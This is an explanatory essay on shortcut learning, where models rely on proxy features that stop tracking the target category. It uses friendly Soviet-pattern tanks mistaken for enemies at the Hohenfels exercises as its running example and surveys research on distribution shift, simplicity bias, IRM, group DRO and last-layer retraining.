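# When the feature a model relies on stops tracking the category that matters

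## Vehicle origin as a sign of hostility: the problem defined

In machine learning, a *proxy* is a feature that a model uses in place of a category it cannot observe directly. The *target category* is the one the decision depends on. A drone's camera cannot detect hostility, but it can capture the shape of a vehicle's hull, which suggests where the vehicle was designed, which in turn suggests whose army is driving it. These inferences can be correct for thousands of sightings and still be wrong where the model is used, because the *context* (the circumstances of use) has changed what the feature indicates about the target category. Researchers have four broad answers to this failure. Some would train the model to ignore the proxy, while others would keep the proxy and give the model the missing context. Others think designers often pick the wrong target and should correct it, and some expect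 a model with broad enough training to infer the context unaided.

People can make this mistake without a model, as soldiers did during US Army exercises in Germany in early 2025.

### Friendly tanks of an enemy pattern

Melfi and David, in *Is That T-72 Friendly?*, describe two exercises at the Joint Multinational Readiness Center in Hohenfels, where they coach the units that direct artillery fire. In one, Allied Spirit 25-01, a Lithuanian brigade commanded a US cavalry squadron, a Lithuanian infantry battalion and a Czech armored troop. Both the friendly force and the opposing force, the units that play the enemy, had T-72s, a Soviet-designed main battle tank, and BMPs, a Soviet-designed infantry fighting vehicle. Throughout the exercise, US forces mistook the Czech T-72s for enemy tanks, and forward observers (the soldiers who call in artillery) and helicopter crews repeatedly targeted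 them. Melfi and David attribute this to an assumption that any Soviet-designed vehicle is hostile.

The Czechs' participation was planned. According to CZ Defence's *Allied Spirit 2025 from the perspective of the 74th Mechanized Battalion* (2025), the Czech contingent had up to 402 soldiers and 50 pieces of ground equipment, in an exercise of nearly 3,000 troops held to practice fighting as a coalition.

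The other exercise, Combined Resolve 25-01, also took place at Hohenfels, according to Peete's *Combined Resolve 25-1 commences* (2025). Melfi and David report that a single US brigade made more than 40 misidentifications there, including several friendly BTRs (Soviet-designed wheeled carriers) that soldiers reported as enemy. They don't give the number of correct identifications, so the error rate is unknown. They also don't say how many of the misidentified vehicles belonged to each side.

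Some units at Hohenfels had also tried AI tools for identifying vehicles. The tools could only tell tracked vehicles from wheeled ones. They could not distinguish a tank from an infantry fighting vehicle, let alone identify national origin, and Melfi and David advise commanders not to rely on them. These tools could not have made the soldiers' mistake, since a model has to recognize a T-72 before it can draw the wrong conclusion from one. Better image recognition would remove that limit, but would also allow the software to repeat the mistake.

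### Shortcuts, core features and spurious features

Machine-learning researchers call a rule like the soldiers' a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Many rules fit the training data. Fewer also fit fresh data from the same source, and fewer still fit data that differ systematically from the training data (an *out-of-distribution* test). A shortcut passes the test on fresh data from the same source but fails the out-of-distribution test, while the rule the designers wanted passes both.

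In one toy example, researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended rule. The network learned location, so it scored well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes.

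A medical example from the same paper is closer to the tank case. A pneumonia classifier learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token that appears on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It made fairly good predictions while learning little about pneumonia, but it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The token indicated how common the disease was at a hospital, much as a Soviet-built tank indicates how common enemies are in an area.

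The analogy with stars and moons is limited because shape was visible in the picture for the network to find, whereas hostility isn't visible in a picture of a T-72. Two T-72s can look identical and belong to opposing armies. Melfi and David note that allied variants have distinct visual signatures, which most soldiers and drone operators don't know, and they want units to train on them. That training would help an observer identify a Soviet-pattern vehicle as Czech, but the observer would still need to know which side the Czechs are on.

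Writers on shortcuts usually divide a model's input into core and spurious features. A *core feature* should stay linked to the label wherever people use the model. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in training, but by some stated standard the model should not use it. Authors differ on the standard, and researchers dispute the word "spurious" itself. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines spurious features as non-essential parts of the input, such as the background of a photograph, whose correlation with the label tends to change when real-world data shift.

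Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a stricter definition. A feature is spurious if, once the core feature is known, it still carries information about the label during training but none during deployment. They can check this in their setting, where a model predicts which of two optimization algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms use only the rank order of candidate solutions, so stretching the scores without changing their order cannot change which algorithm wins. The stretching does change the model's inputs, and the model's R² (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching doesn't affect scored 0.45 with and without it.

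Vehicle origin at Hohenfels probably fails this strict test. The friendly force in Allied Spirit also drove Boxers and other Western vehicles, while Melfi and David list only T-72s and BMPs for the enemy, so an observer who saw a Boxer could be fairly sure it was friendly. A vehicle's design had become weak evidence of its side, but the soldiers kept relying on it as if it were strong.

### An invented example

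The following numbers are invented. Suppose an army logs 10,000 sightings of Soviet-pattern vehicles and later finds out which were hostile. Most of the sightings come from sectors where almost every such vehicle belongs to the enemy. The rest come from one sector where a coalition partner drives the same types. The army's rule is to treat every Soviet-pattern vehicle as hostile.

| Sector | Sightings | Hostile | Not hostile (errors of the rule) | Rule correct |
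|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 9,310 | 190 | 98% |
| Mixed coalition | 500 | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,510 | 490 | 95.1% |

The rule is right 95.1% of the time. The mixed sector has only 5% of the sightings but 300 of the 490 errors, because the rule is wrong for 60% of the vehicles there.

The standard notation for this is P(Y|X), the probability of a label Y given an input X. Let Y be "hostile" and X be "Soviet pattern". Over the whole log, P(Y|X) is 0.951, but it is 0.98 in the ordinary sectors and 0.40 in the mixed one. The overall accuracy is an average of those two figures, weighted by how often each kind of sector turns up. If a fraction *m* of the sightings come from the mixed sector, the rule's accuracy is 0.98 − 0.58*m*, which is 95.1% at *m* = 0.05 and 69% at *m* = 0.5.

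Telling the model the sector raises the best achievable accuracy by only one point, to 96.1%. The most accurate rule is then to call Soviet-pattern vehicles hostile in ordinary sectors and not hostile in the mixed one, which makes 190 + 200 = 390 errors. The kind of error changes far more than the number. Friendly or neutral vehicles marked as hostile fall from 490 to 190, while missed enemy vehicles rise from none to 200. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, though they would matter differently to a Czech tank crew.

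### Covariate shift and concept shift

Conditions of use can differ from conditions of training in the inputs or in what the inputs imply. *Covariate shift* is a change in which inputs occur, P(X), while P(Y|X) stays the same. Usage is a little loose, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "pure covariate drift" only for this case, because the inputs and their link with the label can also change together. *Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now goes with a different probability of the label.

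Hohenfels had both covariate shift and concept shift. The Army's standard recognition test uses still images of vehicles from the front and side, often of poor quality, and Melfi and David complain that drone operators see nothing like them through their own cameras, especially in thermal. That is covariate shift, because the picture looks different but a T-72 is still a T-72. The Czech T-72s are a concept shift, because soldiers could recognize the tank and still be wrong about whose it was. The errors at Hohenfels may have included both kinds, but the published counts don't separate them. Practice with drone imagery would reduce only the recognition errors.

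Whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift depends partly on what the model receives as input. In the invented army example, the mixed sector might grow from 5% of sightings to half. If the model receives both the vehicle's pattern and the sector, this is covariate shift, because only the mix of inputs has changed and the conditional probabilities have not. If the model receives only the pattern, the same change is concept shift, because P(hostile | Soviet pattern) has dropped from 0.951 to 0.69.

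*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes concept shift in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded factors that influence both the input and the label). The paper contrasts this with computer vision, which suffers mostly from covariate shift because human labels stay consistent from one image to the next. Identifying a vehicle as a "T-72" is an ordinary vision problem. Labeling it "hostile" depends on a variable missing from the data, so the task behaves like a tabular problem with a missing column, even though the input is still a photograph.

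The definition of concept shift also has a gap. The usual measure averages the difference between how the two settings label the same input. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this fails when the new setting contains inputs that training never covered, such as an allied tank with a turret that appears in no training image. Those inputs have no training value of P(Y|X) to compare with, and that value could mathematically be anything. Chen and Xia instead use entropic optimal transport to match inputs from the two settings, keeping the total distance between matched inputs as small as possible so that most pairs are near neighbors. They then average the distance between the label probabilities across the pairs.

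For a yes-or-no label, that distance is the difference between two probabilities. In the invented example, the input is "Soviet pattern" in both settings, so no matching is necessary. If a model were trained on the whole log and then used only in the mixed sector, the covariate shift would be zero and the concept shift would be 0.951 − 0.40 = 0.551.

### How a valid proxy can mislead

The rule "Soviet pattern means hostile" is statistically valid in the invented log, and checking it against the data confirms the 95.1% figure. Such a proxy can still be wrong in use in at least three ways, and each leaves different evidence.

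In the example as it stands, the average hides a local exception. The exception is already in the log, with correct labels, and an analyst who splits the sightings by sector will find it in minutes. But the analyst may not know to split by sector, because the log could equally be split by weather, time of day or type of sensor.

The recorded label can differ from what the decision needs. Suppose nobody verified the sightings in the mixed sector, and the observers there wrote "hostile" for every Soviet-pattern vehicle, as the soldiers at Hohenfels tended to. According to the log, the rule would then be right for 9,810 of 10,000 vehicles, or 98.1%, and for all 500 in the mixed sector. The score would be higher because the labels were worse, and splitting the results by sector would only add to the false reassurance. In a milder version of the problem, the observers make no mistake. "T-72" was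 an accurate label for every Czech tank in Allied Spirit, but it recorded the vehicle's type when the gunners needed to know its side.

The context can also change what the feature means while the inputs look the same. Suppose observers have verified every label in a sector, and 98% of the Soviet-pattern vehicles there are hostile. A partner nation then moves in a T-72 battalion, and the share falls to 40%. The cameras still record the same kind of tank on the same roads. An analyst checking the old log would find no wrong labels and no sign of the change, because the relevant information is in a movement order that the model never received.

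Allied Spirit looks most like this last case, since the soldiers seem to have applied a rule learned elsewhere to a brigade that had Czech tanks in it. This is an interpretation, because Melfi and David say only that the vehicles looked familiar, not where the soldiers learned the rule. One kind of failure can also lead to another. If reports from a changed sector go unchecked into the next training set, the change in context introduces wrong labels.

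### Shared equipment in war

Exercise organizers can choose to put T-72s on both sides, but the same overlap also occurs unplanned in war. Williams and Rands (2022), writing for the defense publisher Janes four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, observed that much of the equipment on the two sides was of the same type or shared a design lineage. The two sides' equipment was hard to tell apart at the ranges at which modern weapons engage. In such a war, either army can infer very little about whose vehicle it is seeing from the fact that it is Soviet-designed.

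Both armies improvised new signs. Russian crews spray-painted markings on their vehicles, and Ukrainian soldiers wore fluorescent armbands. Williams and Rands add that armored crews near the front were likely to keep their barrels pointed toward the threat to signal their intentions. These signs are also proxies, and they work only as long as everyone on one side uses them as agreed and nobody on the other side copies them. Williams and Rands think no method of telling friend from foe is foolproof. They see more promise in systems that supply context by tracking where friendly units are, but both armies could jam the satellite and radio signals these systems need.

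Even nationality can fail as a sign of hostility. The U.S. Army's *Combined Resolve XII* (2019) describes an earlier exercise in which Ukrainian soldiers and vehicles took part on both sides. Michael Sticco, a US platoon leader there, identified vehicles by paint color. The friendly Ukrainians had dark olive vehicles, and the Americans mostly had tan tanks.

The problem is not limited to Soviet designs. Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on March 1, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. According to US Central Command (CENTCOM), in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defenses shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

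It is less clear who fired and why. Press reports named a Kuwaiti F/A-18, a US-designed fighter. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, says the report that a single F/A-18 shot down all three is uncorroborated. He also relays a claim Iranian pilots made on state television that they had raided a US base in Kuwait in F-5s and that the confusion led to the shootings. Whether or not their claim is true, Iran does fly the F-5, which is also US-designed, so both sides of this war use US-designed aircraft.

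The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both the F/A-18 and the F-15E carry electronic systems for identifying friendly aircraft. It is not known why these did not prevent the shooting. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still cited only CENTCOM's March statement for the three losses and gave no cause. In December, Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) again attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses without giving a cause. None of these accounts connects the error to the aircraft's design or to a trained model.

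## Why training favours the easier feature

Even if a model received the context that a photograph of a T-72 leaves out, the model might not use it. Training can produce a model that relies on a proxy even when the input also contains a feature that predicts the label better.

### What the loss function measures

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization*, adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss on the training data, where the loss is a number that measures the error on each example. A common one is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). Here *m*, the *margin*, is the size of the model's score for an example, with a plus sign if the score points to the correct label and a minus sign otherwise. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, and it grows as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. It doesn't depend on why a feature predicts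 the label. A metal token on an X-ray therefore lowers the loss as much as a sign of disease does, if it is equally easy to use and equally accurate in the training data.

The logistic loss also never reaches zero. A model that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, and a feature that is right more often than wrong can help with that.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a case in which a shortcut was unnecessary. Each example consisted of 300 numbers. One, the perfect feature, always equaled the label, and 298 were random noise. The remaining number, the shortcut, was ten times as large as the perfect feature and agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified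 all of them correctly but got fewer than 40% of the test examples right. It would have scored 100% on both using the perfect feature alone.

Many settings of the weights classify the training data perfectly here. Training with the logistic loss moves toward the setting that gives every example an adequate margin with the smallest weights. A small weight on a large shortcut gives a large margin on 90% of the examples, and the model can fit the other 100 or so by memorizing their noise, which doesn't help it classify new examples. Puli and colleagues proved that this combination needs smaller weights than relying mainly on the perfect feature if the exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut is large enough and there is enough noise to memorize.

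### Simplicity bias

In that example the shortcut was easier to use because it was larger. *Simplicity bias* is the more general tendency of gradient descent, the standard training method, to fit easily computed features first. Gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so the model learns a feature earlier if using it lowers the loss quickly from the starting weights.

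Theorists can work out exactly the order in which a two-layer linear network learns features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) explains that such a network, starting from small weights, learns features one at a time. The time each takes is inversely proportional to its strength, which depends on how large the feature is and how closely it follows the label, so a feature half as strong takes about twice as long.

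*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. In one test, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's values were scaled up to 64 times the size. Nonlinear networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks showed a stronger bias. Linear models showed little of this bias, but unlike the data used by Puli and colleagues, these data had no noise for them to memorize. The effect also appeared in images of a circle and a square whose colors both predicted the label. ResNet-18, a standard vision network, relied too much on the larger shape even when that shape's color was the less reliable predictor.

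The bias can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. The complex features were enough for perfect accuracy, but randomizing all 249 did not change the networks' performance. Randomizing the simple feature reduced it to chance.

### The XOR proof

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that an easy feature can block a better one. The inputs are lists of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither of these two numbers predicts the label on its own. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, called the minority group. The other numbers are noise.

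XOR resembles a proxy whose meaning depends on context. If Soviet designs belonged to the enemy in one sector and to friendly forces in another, and the reverse held for Western designs, a model would need both the design and the sector to do better than chance.

The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by a positive or negative weight and averages the results. Both layers start from small random weights and learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a fresh random batch of examples at each step.

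Very early in training, each neuron's weight on the third number takes the same sign as its output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the weight on the third number grows exponentially. Soon the network's answer on nearly every input is the third number. The XOR weights also grow exponentially, but from an initial push smaller by a factor of roughly √*d*. Only inputs whose first two numbers decide whether a neuron is active move that neuron toward XOR, and such inputs are rare because there is so much noise.

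This head start then keeps the network from learning XOR. The better the network already does on an example, the less that example changes the weights. Once the spurious feature gives the majority examples a large margin, their effect shrinks exponentially and the XOR weights almost stop growing. The network gets the minority examples wrong, so each one still has a strong effect, but the theorem assumes they are too rare to matter. For large *d*, after about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature, accuracy is near 100% on the majority and near 0% on the minority.

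The assumption about rarity is strong, because λ must shrink toward zero faster than 1/log *d*. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a full proof. In this case, the spurious weight stops growing once it no longer helps on the majority more than it hurts on the minority, so the network still makes errors on the minority that learning XOR can correct. In simulations with enough exceptions, some neurons learned XOR around step 500 while others kept the spurious feature, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

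In the simplified calculation for a single neuron, XOR grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. This rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions but only 0.09 when 1% are. Rare exceptions can therefore delay the better feature for a long time without blocking it forever.

### Attraction, dominance and failure

In the XOR proof, training favours the shortcut even though the better feature predicts the label perfectly. Training can also favour a shortcut because it is the better predictor in the training data. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, studies that case in a model small enough to solve exactly. Li distinguishes three events: the shortcut gains weight, it comes to dominate the decision, and the model fails on new data.

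The model has two features, each +1 or −1. The stable feature has the same correlation γ with the label everywhere. The other feature, the shortcut, has a correlation that averages ρ_train in the training data and is ρ_test where people use the model. A feature with correlation *c* matches the label (1 + *c*)/2 of the time, so a correlation of 0 is no better than chance and a correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Training minimizes the logistic loss plus a penalty on large weights.

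| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| Attraction: the shortcut gets some positive weight | ρ_train > 0 |
| Dominance: the shortcut decides every classification | ρ_train > γ |
| Failure: the model does worse than the stable feature alone | ρ_train > γ and ρ_test < γ |
| Severe failure: the model does worse than chance | ρ_train > γ and ρ_test < 0 |

If the shortcut has no weight, giving it some lowers the training loss whenever ρ_train is positive, even if the stable feature is perfect. With a perfect stable feature, this causes no errors, because the stable feature ends up with the larger weight and determines the prediction when the two features disagree. The linear model of Puli and colleagues failed despite a perfect stable feature, but its shortcut was ten times larger and it could also memorize noise.

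If the shortcut is more accurate than the stable feature in training, the shortcut gets the larger weight. This is because any solution that gives the stable feature the larger weight has a higher loss than the same solution with the two weights swapped. The stable feature then has no effect on the classification.

In Li's numerical example, the stable feature is right 77.5% of the time in training (γ = 0.55) and the shortcut is right 90% of the time (ρ_train = 0.80), so the model learns to use the shortcut. When ρ_test is −0.30, the model is wrong 65% of the time, while the stable feature would be wrong only 22.5% of the time. When ρ_test is 0.70, the same model is wrong only 15% of the time, and switching to the stable feature would raise its error rate to 22.5%.

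The training data and the weights are the same in both cases, so inspecting them can't show which of these will happen. Predicting that requires knowing how the shortcut relates to the label where the model is used. More training data of the same kind would only make the model more likely to pick the shortcut. If training simply picked whichever feature made fewer errors, the chance of picking the shortcut would be above 99% with 600 examples, according to Li's bound.

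### When the better feature catches up

More data can help if the core feature is also the more accurate one in training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the data. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to describe the model, plus the number of bits the model leaves unexplained in each example. A shortcut takes fewer bits to describe but leaves more unexplained. To use invented numbers, if the core feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives the shorter description only when there are more than 10,000 examples.

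One test of this theory used handwritten digits with added colors and watermarks, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. The dataset sizes at which the theory predicted networks would switch between features correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which they actually switched. When complex watermarks specific to each training environment predicted the label better than the digit did, networks relied on the digit at moderate dataset sizes and on the watermarks at larger ones. Relying on the watermarks lowers the error in familiar environments but can raise it in new ones.

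The feature a model relies on can also change within one training run. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a network on coloured digits. The network learned the colour quickly but later relied mainly on the digit. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) notes that ResNets trained on single-object images learn colour first but end up relying on shape.

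### Where networks encode spurious features

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, fine-tuned four kinds of vision network on clean images and on skewed ones. A watermark, a background or a person's gender predicted the label in the skewed images. Training on these images raised the error rate on clean test images, from 7.2% to 52.4% in the worst case. To find which parts of a network were responsible, they divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean images and the others on skewed ones.

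No single block accounted for all the damage. The early and middle blocks mostly made the spurious feature available to later ones, and which blocks contributed most depended on the feature. In DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, these were the second and third blocks for the watermark and the fifth for gender. Information about the core feature mostly reached the last layer. When only that layer learned from clean images, 67% to 88% of the extra errors disappeared under the more common skews, which is encouraging for last-layer retraining.

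These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so they had useful object features before training on the skewed data. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network started from random weights, and in their extreme case it would contain almost no XOR feature to recover. But their simulations with more exceptions produced separate groups of neurons for the two features. The separation seems less clean in real networks. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that spurious features are only partially separated, to a degree that varies between architectures.

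### From toy models to large networks

None of these proofs covers a large modern network. Li's distinction between using a shortcut and failing because of it doesn't depend on network size, but the exact thresholds hold only for two equally usable features whose errors are independent.

Evidence that networks learn simple patterns first extends well beyond toy models. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reports that language models learn early in training how often single words and pairs of words occur, and that such patterns hold across model sizes and architectures. The paper also questions whether training favours simplicity itself, since it may instead favour patterns that occur often, and simple patterns may just happen to be common in the data. Researchers also disagree about what "simple" means, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes several definitions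 that are not equivalent. That makes it hard to say in advance which of two features in a drone image a network will learn first.

The training method and batch size can also affect which feature a network relies on. With Muon, a newer method that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, a network learns features together instead of one by one. Dragutinović and colleagues compared Muon with SGD on handwritten digits, adding to each image a pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. The SGD-trained network relied more on the digit and the Muon-trained network more on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel bright enough, Muon did better than SGD, because simplicity bias now favoured the pixel. Li, Gai and Zhang found that smaller batches reduced reliance on the shortcut.

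Large models also usually get broad pretraining before they learn a particular task. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, so a model could switch to them with less data. Their experiments used networks with random starting weights and did not test this.

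## First view: train the model not to use the proxy

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that lowers its loss, so one response to a misleading proxy is to change the training. The case for this is strongest when errors can do serious harm. If people know that a feature misleads in some places, they shouldn't use it to decide whether to fire on a vehicle or treat a patient. A model that relies only on features whose link with the label holds everywhere also needs no warning when the context changes, because those links still hold. This is useful because people often don't use warnings. In Allied Spirit, soldiers mistook Czech tanks for the enemy's even though the Czechs' participation was planned.

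### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize hospitals. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained models on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, then tested them on new images from the same hospitals and from the others.

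Each network's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.815 in Indiana. It also scored lower on each training hospital separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. In the combined test, most patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most patients without it came from the NIH, so ranking Mount Sinai patients higher was usually correct. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861.

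To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates encouraged the shortcut, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
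| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates at the hospitals were equal, recognizing the hospital didn't lower the loss, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the rates diverged, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The study is stronger evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal score than that it made the network worse elsewhere, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest Indiana score runs from 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps the interval for the balanced set. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher score in Indiana than the networks trained on one, though those intervals overlap too.

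Zech and colleagues found the metal tokens influential but unnecessary, though later papers often attribute the result to them. Ye and colleagues, for example, describe the networks as relying on the tokens instead of on signs of disease. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. When they divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would leave many other clues.

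Using the model in only one hospital wouldn't remove the problem either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department ones with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient department and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### Invariant risk minimization

Nobody can list every trace that a hospital leaves on an image, so it would help if training could find the unstable features itself. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to do this by comparing *environments*, which are sets of training data collected under different conditions.

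*Invariant Risk Minimization* begins with a small model of cause and effect. A cause X₁ produces the quantity to predict, Y = X₁ + noise, and Y then produces a side effect, X₂ = Y + noise. The noise in Y has variance σ², and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). The weight on X₂ is 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.95 where it is 20. If something unrelated to Y later changes X₂, any rule that uses X₂ can be wrong by an unlimited amount, while the rule Y = X₁ stays as accurate as before. This is the formal argument for using stable features. A learner can detect from the training data that the link between X₂ and Y is unstable, because the best weight on X₂ differs between the two environments.

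Invariant risk minimization (IRM) makes stability a condition of training. A representation Φ turns each input into a set of features, a classifier *w* turns the features into a prediction, and Rᵉ is the average loss in environment *e*. The aim is to

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

Φ has to discard any feature whose link with the label varies between environments, because keeping it will usually make the best *w* differ between them, which breaks the condition.

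This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues also proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ produces the prediction itself and *w* is only a multiplier. The gradient measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss in that environment. A model that uses an unstable feature tends to be overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another, so the objective penalizes it, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

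"Invariant Risk Minimization" reports a test of IRMv1 on handwritten digits colored red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit predicted the label 75% of the time. The color predicted it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw the images in grayscale scored 73.0% on the test, so IRMv1 recovered most of the accuracy possible without color.

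IRM requires a record of which environment each training example came from, but not of which feature is spurious. The spurious feature's correlation with the label must also differ between environments. Two random halves of one dataset contain the same correlations, so comparing them can't show which feature is spurious. For the same reason, an army log that left out the sector would be no use for IRM.

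### Group distributionally robust optimization

A designer who already suspects that a model will rely on a particular spurious feature can use that suspicion in training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the training data into groups by label and spurious feature. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, the groups are waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

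Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize max_g E_{(x,y)∼P_g}[ℓ(θ; (x, y))] over the model's weights θ,

where P_g is the distribution of examples in group *g* and ℓ is the loss on one example. Under ordinary training, the waterbirds on land contribute about 1% of the average. Under group DRO, they determine the whole objective whenever their loss is the highest.

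Group DRO by itself did not help on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a spurious clue to hair color. *Worst-group accuracy* (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) was 41.1% with or without it. A large network can fit every training example, including those where the proxy fails, which leaves group DRO almost no training loss to reduce in the worst group.

Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With early stopping, it reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 88.3% in CelebA, compared with 60.0% and 41.1% for the best results of ordinary training. Its average accuracy was three to four points lower than that of ordinary training run to completion.

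Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though not when the model is in use. Someone has to identify the spurious feature before training and label it throughout the data.

### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reduced that work considerably. They treat a network as a feature extractor φ followed by a final layer that gives each feature a weight. The whole network gets ordinary training first. They then freeze φ, discard the final layer and fit a new one, W, on a small balanced set D̂ that contains equally many examples from each group:

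minimize the average of ℓ(Wφ(x), y) over D̂, plus λ‖W‖₁.

The last term penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero and so removes features from the decision. Only the balanced set needs group labels. Fitting one layer takes minutes on a single GPU, even for a large image dataset.

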